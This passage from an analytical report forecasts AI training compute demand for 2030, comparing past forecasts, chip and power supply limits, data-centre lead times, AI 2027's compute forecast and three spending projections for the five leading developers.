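Confusing one training run with total demand also makes spending limits look tighter than they are. No known run has cost close to Carey's $20 billion ceiling or the $13 billion spent finding the Higgs boson. But OpenAI's total cloud computing bill was $16 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year. Both figures include inference. A forecast that capped a company's yearly spending on AI compute at $20 billion would have been far too low.

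### Slower growth and higher spending

Claims that spending "must soon stop" often combine a claim about the growth rate with a claim about the amount. Increasing spending on a $1 million run 11.5-fold adds about $10 million, while increasing spending on a $490 million run 3.5-fold adds $1.2 billion. Spending can therefore become much larger even when its growth rate falls sharply.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* interprets the early 2020s as a sign that demand for the largest models was slowing. Compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, as it said, but demand was still rising rapidly, with compute growing fivefold each year. Lohn and Musser were more careful and expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. But they also advised policymakers to rely more on talent than on outspending rivals, and the developers that later led the field bought far more compute.

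The limits can change, and one that depends on what companies earn has to change when AI brings in more revenue. Carey based the company limit on research budgets from 2017, when AI brought in little revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, about the size of Google's research budget in 2017.

An extrapolation's accuracy seems to depend more on how much growth it predicts than on how long the trend has already lasted. OpenAI's trend was based on six years of data and Cottier and colleagues' on eight. But continuing OpenAI's trend for five years would have required about 200,000 times as much compute, which no company could finance. Cottier and colleagues' trend required costs to rise 28-fold in just under four years, which several companies could finance. A trend that companies can afford to continue may still break for other reasons.

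Five forecasts are too few to show how reliable either kind of argument is, and they aren't independent. Carey tested OpenAI's trend, and so did Lohn and Musser, so its failure doesn't count as three separate results. The verdicts on Cotra and on Cottier and colleagues both depend on Grok 4, whose estimated cost could be off by a factor of two. People still discuss these five forecasts, and less prominent ones may have done better or worse. All five cover years in which the leading developers could keep raising money, so a prediction that spending would stop because investors withdrew or customers left has not yet been tested in a period when money was hard to raise.

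## How much training compute will be demanded by 2030?

The five leading developers will probably use between 1e30 and 4e30 FLOP for R&D in 2030, about 60 to 250 times the illustrative total of 1.6e28 for 2025. That would be growth of 2.3- to 3-fold a year, slower than the fourfold growth in their computing capacity in 2025. They might want more compute at today's prices, but chip makers are unlikely to produce enough.

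### How fast is supply growing?

Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July 2026. Epoch AI's older estimate that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge.

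When sales grow this fast, recent chips make up most of the world's stock, so the stock soon grows at nearly the same rate as sales. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including roughly 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The supply of processors did not limit production. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. Some suppliers can still expand quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

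Chips are improving faster at inference than at training. Over a year, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Training depends more on raw computing power, so the slower rate is the better guide to training capacity.

### When the leading developers run out of other users' chips

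OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through an example in which their share starts at 20%, their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the share passes 80% after three years. The table applies the same calculation to all five leading developers, which together had about 38% at the end of 2025.

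| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | Reach 80% if world compute grows 3× a year | Reach 80% if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | late 2030 | late 2028 |
| All five | 38% | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |

The dates depend on other users giving up their chips. Google and Meta earn much of their revenue from advertising systems that run on AI chips, so they are unlikely to give up all of those chips. The developers' growth would probably start to slow well before 80%.

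Once the developers have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would then have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year (4 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output and 3% of US GDP. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and then grows 2.7-fold a year, it reaches $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers this kind of growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

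Even the current growth in chip supply would be hard to sustain. It relies on the largest cloud companies raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, their spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4.9 trillion in 2030. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or issue shares to keep expanding. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its share before the AI boom.

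Training compute would keep growing even if capital spending stayed flat, because companies would still add chips every year and each new generation would do more arithmetic per dollar.

### What limits the largest run?

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

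| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | Limited by the time each training step takes | 3e30–1e32 |

Latency matters because each training step has to finish before the next one starts. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but the benefit shrinks beyond a certain point. The data estimate includes images, video and audio as well as text, and synthetic data could raise it.

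Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A 2e29 FLOP run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

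The study was too cautious about the supply of power. It projected that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, estimates that the world already had about that much at the start of 2026. Roughly 70% of AI compute is in the United States, which suggests that the country had about 20 gigawatts by then. At the study's growth rate, it would have had only 6 or 7.

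The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 30% utilisation, the whole site could perform about 2.5e28 FLOP in 8.6 months, the best run length calculated earlier. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need eight times as many chips to finish in the same time. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months after Hyperion, a large enough site would exist by late 2029 and could finish the run in mid-2030.

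These limits apply to one training run. If each of five developers used 2e29 FLOP for final runs in 2030, and total R&D took five or six times as much, together they would need 5e30 to 6e30 FLOP. But the study assumed that the best-supplied company would have a third of all AI power capacity. Five companies can't each have a third, so that total would require much more power than the study expected.

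### Longer projects, slower growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of developers' compute would slow before the physical limits did much to stop it. Investors don't know how much a larger system will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and look at the results of each. Larger steps take longer because they require new kinds of construction:

| Main task | Compute investment | Lead time |
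|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have $1 trillion worth in about 2030. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, which means average growth of 1.5-fold a year. If the $30 billion of R&D spending in the illustrative 2025 case grew at that slower rate, it would reach about $240 billion and 1e30 FLOP in 2030.

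So far, investors have waited less than the argument assumed. They lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's infrastructure, much of it before the company's revenue jumped, and OpenAI's compute spending tripled instead of slowing. Projects can also move faster than planned. The 2025 article expected Hyperion to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the capacity now planned for January 2028 would need more than that. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect of lead times might be only half what it estimated.

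Chip factories are harder to speed up. A company that starts an advanced factory in 2027 can't expect its full output until 2031 or 2032. Chip supply in 2030 will therefore depend on existing factories, upgrades to them and projects already under way. More spending in 2028 would mostly raise the price of chips for 2030, unless chip makers could switch production from phones and other products to AI chips.

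### AI 2027's compute forecast against the evidence

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, which projects the compute behind the scenario, Dean (2025) expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. Together, these would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year because its share of the world's chips would also rise.

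The next table compares the forecast with later evidence. The capital spending data come from JPMorganChase, and the power estimate comes from Europe 2031. OpenAI stands in for the leading developer.

| Quantity | Forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, about 16 million working |
| World AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold, on the current trend |
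| AI capital spending, 2025 | $400 billion | over $400 billion |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | $600 billion | over $600 billion |
| AI power demand, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
| Leading developer's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Leading developer's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |

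The forecasts of spending and chips were accurate or slightly low. The forecast of power was too low by half, partly because Dean expected chips to need about 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025, while OpenAI's data centres had about 1,100 watts of capacity for each.

The forecast missed most clearly on the largest training run, where it was eight times too high, though an undisclosed run could narrow the gap. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) also finds compute mostly on pace except for the largest run. The project's best guess was that nobody had trained a model much larger than GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than twice as much compute.

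The forecast for the largest run was probably too high. Dean assumed that 40% of the leading developer's compute would go to training runs and only 5% to research experiments, but final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024.

### Will supply slow after 2027?

Dean expected the factories that make processors to become a bottleneck after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Given his figure of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the world would have about 520 million in mid-2030.

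Europe 2031 forecasts a similar slowdown, with yearly growth in AI power capacity falling from 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world would have about 370 gigawatts. The main limit is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML makes them, and Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 will be in use by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. This forecast builds on the AI Futures Project's work, so its agreement with Dean's forecast is weak confirmation.

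The consultancy McKinsey has a much lower projection, cited by The Information, that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and require nearly $7 trillion of investment in total. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building that much capacity from nothing would cost $5.9 trillion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the total to $7.8 trillion.

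To compare these forecasts, suppose 16 million H100-equivalents used 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and computing power per watt improves 1.28-fold a year, the historical rate in the 2024 study. Europe 2031's forecast implies roughly 300 gigawatts in mid-2030, enough for about 490 million H100-equivalents. McKinsey's 156 gigawatts would support about 250 million. If the stock of computing power instead grew 2.5-fold every year, it would reach about 990 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030.

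### Three projections

The projections start with the $30 billion that five developers spent on R&D compute in the illustrative 2025 case. Price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year in all three, so compute in 2030 is

1.6e28 × growth in spending since 2025 × 1.49^5

In the fast projection, spending triples every year. In the middle one, it triples in 2026 and 2027 and then grows 1.7-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the largest cloud companies' capital spending. In the slow one, it grows 1.7-fold every year.

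| Year | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 2026 | $90 billion | $90 billion | $51 billion |
| 2027 | $270 billion | $270 billion | $87 billion |
| 2028 | $810 billion | $460 billion | $150 billion |
| 2029 | $2.4 trillion | $780 billion | $250 billion |
| 2030 | $7.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $430 billion |
| Compute in 2030 (FLOP) | 2.9e31 | 5.2e30 | 1.7e30 |

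The first year has roughly matched the assumptions of the fast and middle projections. Anthropic and OpenAI will together spend about $79 billion on compute in 2026, 3.5 times as much as in 2025, if Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill is the same as its third-quarter bill. Even if the R&D share of that spending fell from 60% to 50%, R&D spending would grow 2.9-fold.

Another tripling in 2027 is plausible but less certain. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts that year. If it reached 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, it would have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Dean's forecast for 2027 fits the middle projection well. The forecast implies about 9e28 FLOP of R&D compute for the leading developer, which is also what OpenAI would have under the middle projection if it kept 28% of the five developers' total.

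If price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year, its longer-run rate, the middle projection would fall from 5.2e30 to 3.2e30 FLOP for the same money. Chip rents rose in 2026, so developers that rent may have got no improvement that year. Assuming lower utilisation for experiments, as in the refined 2025 total of 8.8e27 FLOP, would reduce all three projections by almost half without changing the number of chips needed.

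### Are there enough chips and money?

At 30% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 9.4e21 FLOP in a year. Dividing each projection by that figure gives the number of chips that would have to run R&D workloads all year. The table compares those numbers with the supply forecasts for mid-2030.

| Projection | H100-equivalents for R&D | Share of 990 million | Share of 490 million | Share of 250 million |
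|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.1 billion | 310% | 620% | 1,200% |
| Middle | 560 million | 56% | 110% | 220% |
| Slow | 180 million | 18% | 37% | 70% |

The fast projection is impossible on any of these forecasts. Even if chip sales kept growing at the current rate, the developers would need three times the world's supply. If they had $7.3 trillion to spend, most of it would go into higher prices. If R&D made up 60% of their compute spending, the total would be about $12 trillion, more than a third of today's US GDP. That would be possible only if the economy were much larger and chip production grew much faster.

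The middle projection is barely possible, and only if supply stays on its current trend. R&D would use 56% of the world's AI compute, and serving customers would bring the developers' share to 93%. The total bill would be about $2.2 trillion, around 2% of the world's output. For OpenAI and Anthropic to earn that much by 2030, their combined revenue run rate, which was $105 billion in August 2026, would have to slightly more than double every year. They have recently grown faster than that, but few industries are large enough to provide so much revenue.

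The slow projection is easier to fund. Each developer would spend an average of about $140 billion on all its compute in 2030, and Anthropic's existing commitments average $106 billion a year until then. The five developers would need about 60% of the world's AI compute for R&D and inference under Europe 2031's supply forecast, and slightly more than all of it under McKinsey's.

The slow projection also starts too low, given what has happened in 2026. If spending triples in 2026 and grows 1.7-fold a year afterwards, it reaches about $750 billion in 2030 and buys 2.9e30 FLOP. R&D would then take up about a third of the world's AI compute if supply stays on trend, or nearly two-thirds if supply follows Europe 2031's forecast.

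Another way to estimate demand is to start from chip supply. Suppose the five developers get 80% of the world's AI compute in 2030 and use half of it for R&D. They would then use 3.7e30 FLOP for R&D if chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 1.8e30 under Europe 2031's forecast, and 0.9e30 under McKinsey's. Rounded, these results give the range of 1e30 to 4e30 FLOP.

### More developers or less R&D

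In the middle projection, each of the five developers spends about $440 billion in total on compute in 2030. The table keeps that figure fixed and varies the number of developers and the share of spending that goes to R&D.

| Developers | R&D share 60% | R&D share 50% | R&D share 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1e30 | 2.6e30 | 2.1e30 |
| 5 | 5.2e30 | 4.3e30 | 3.5e30 |
| 8 | 8.3e30 | 6.9e30 | 5.5e30 |

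The scenario in the bottom row is not feasible, because eight developers of this size would need about one and a half times the world's AI compute, even if supply stayed on trend. They would have to use fewer chips each or pay higher prices. The number of large developers therefore matters less in 2030 than now, when a new one can still take chips from other users.

Smaller developers would add little. Epoch AI projects roughly 200 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030. Two hundred runs of exactly that size would total 2e28 FLOP, or 0.4% of the middle projection. Fifty developers like MiniMax and Z.ai would have added 30% to R&D spending in 2025, but if their budgets grew only 1.7-fold a year, they would add about 10% to the middle projection in 2030. Ordinary fine-tuning would add even less, since adding 1% would take more than a billion of the $80 jobs.

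The R&D share is harder to predict. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that infrastructure revenue from training and fine-tuning will rise from $127 billion in 2025 to $336 billion in 2030, while revenue from inference rises from $101 billion to $532 billion. Inference would overtake training in 2027, and training's share of their combined revenue would fall from 56% to 39%. If the developers' R&D share fell in proportion, the middle projection would drop to about 3.6e30 FLOP.

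S&P Global's growth rate for training, 21% a year, looks too low for the leading developers. At that rate, their $30 billion would grow to only $79 billion in 2030, less than the middle projection for 2026. But S&P's forecast covers the whole market, including many companies that run models without training any.

Dean expected the opposite shift, with the leading developer's R&D share rising from about 68% in 2025 to 83% in late 2027 as AI agents take over research and need more compute to test their ideas. That would raise the middle projection to 7.2e30 FLOP if total spending stayed the same. Anthropic's R&D share has probably fallen since 2025, even though Claude now leads about a quarter of its R&D work. For Dean's shift to happen, using a chip for experiments would have to become worth more to a developer than using it to serve paying customers.
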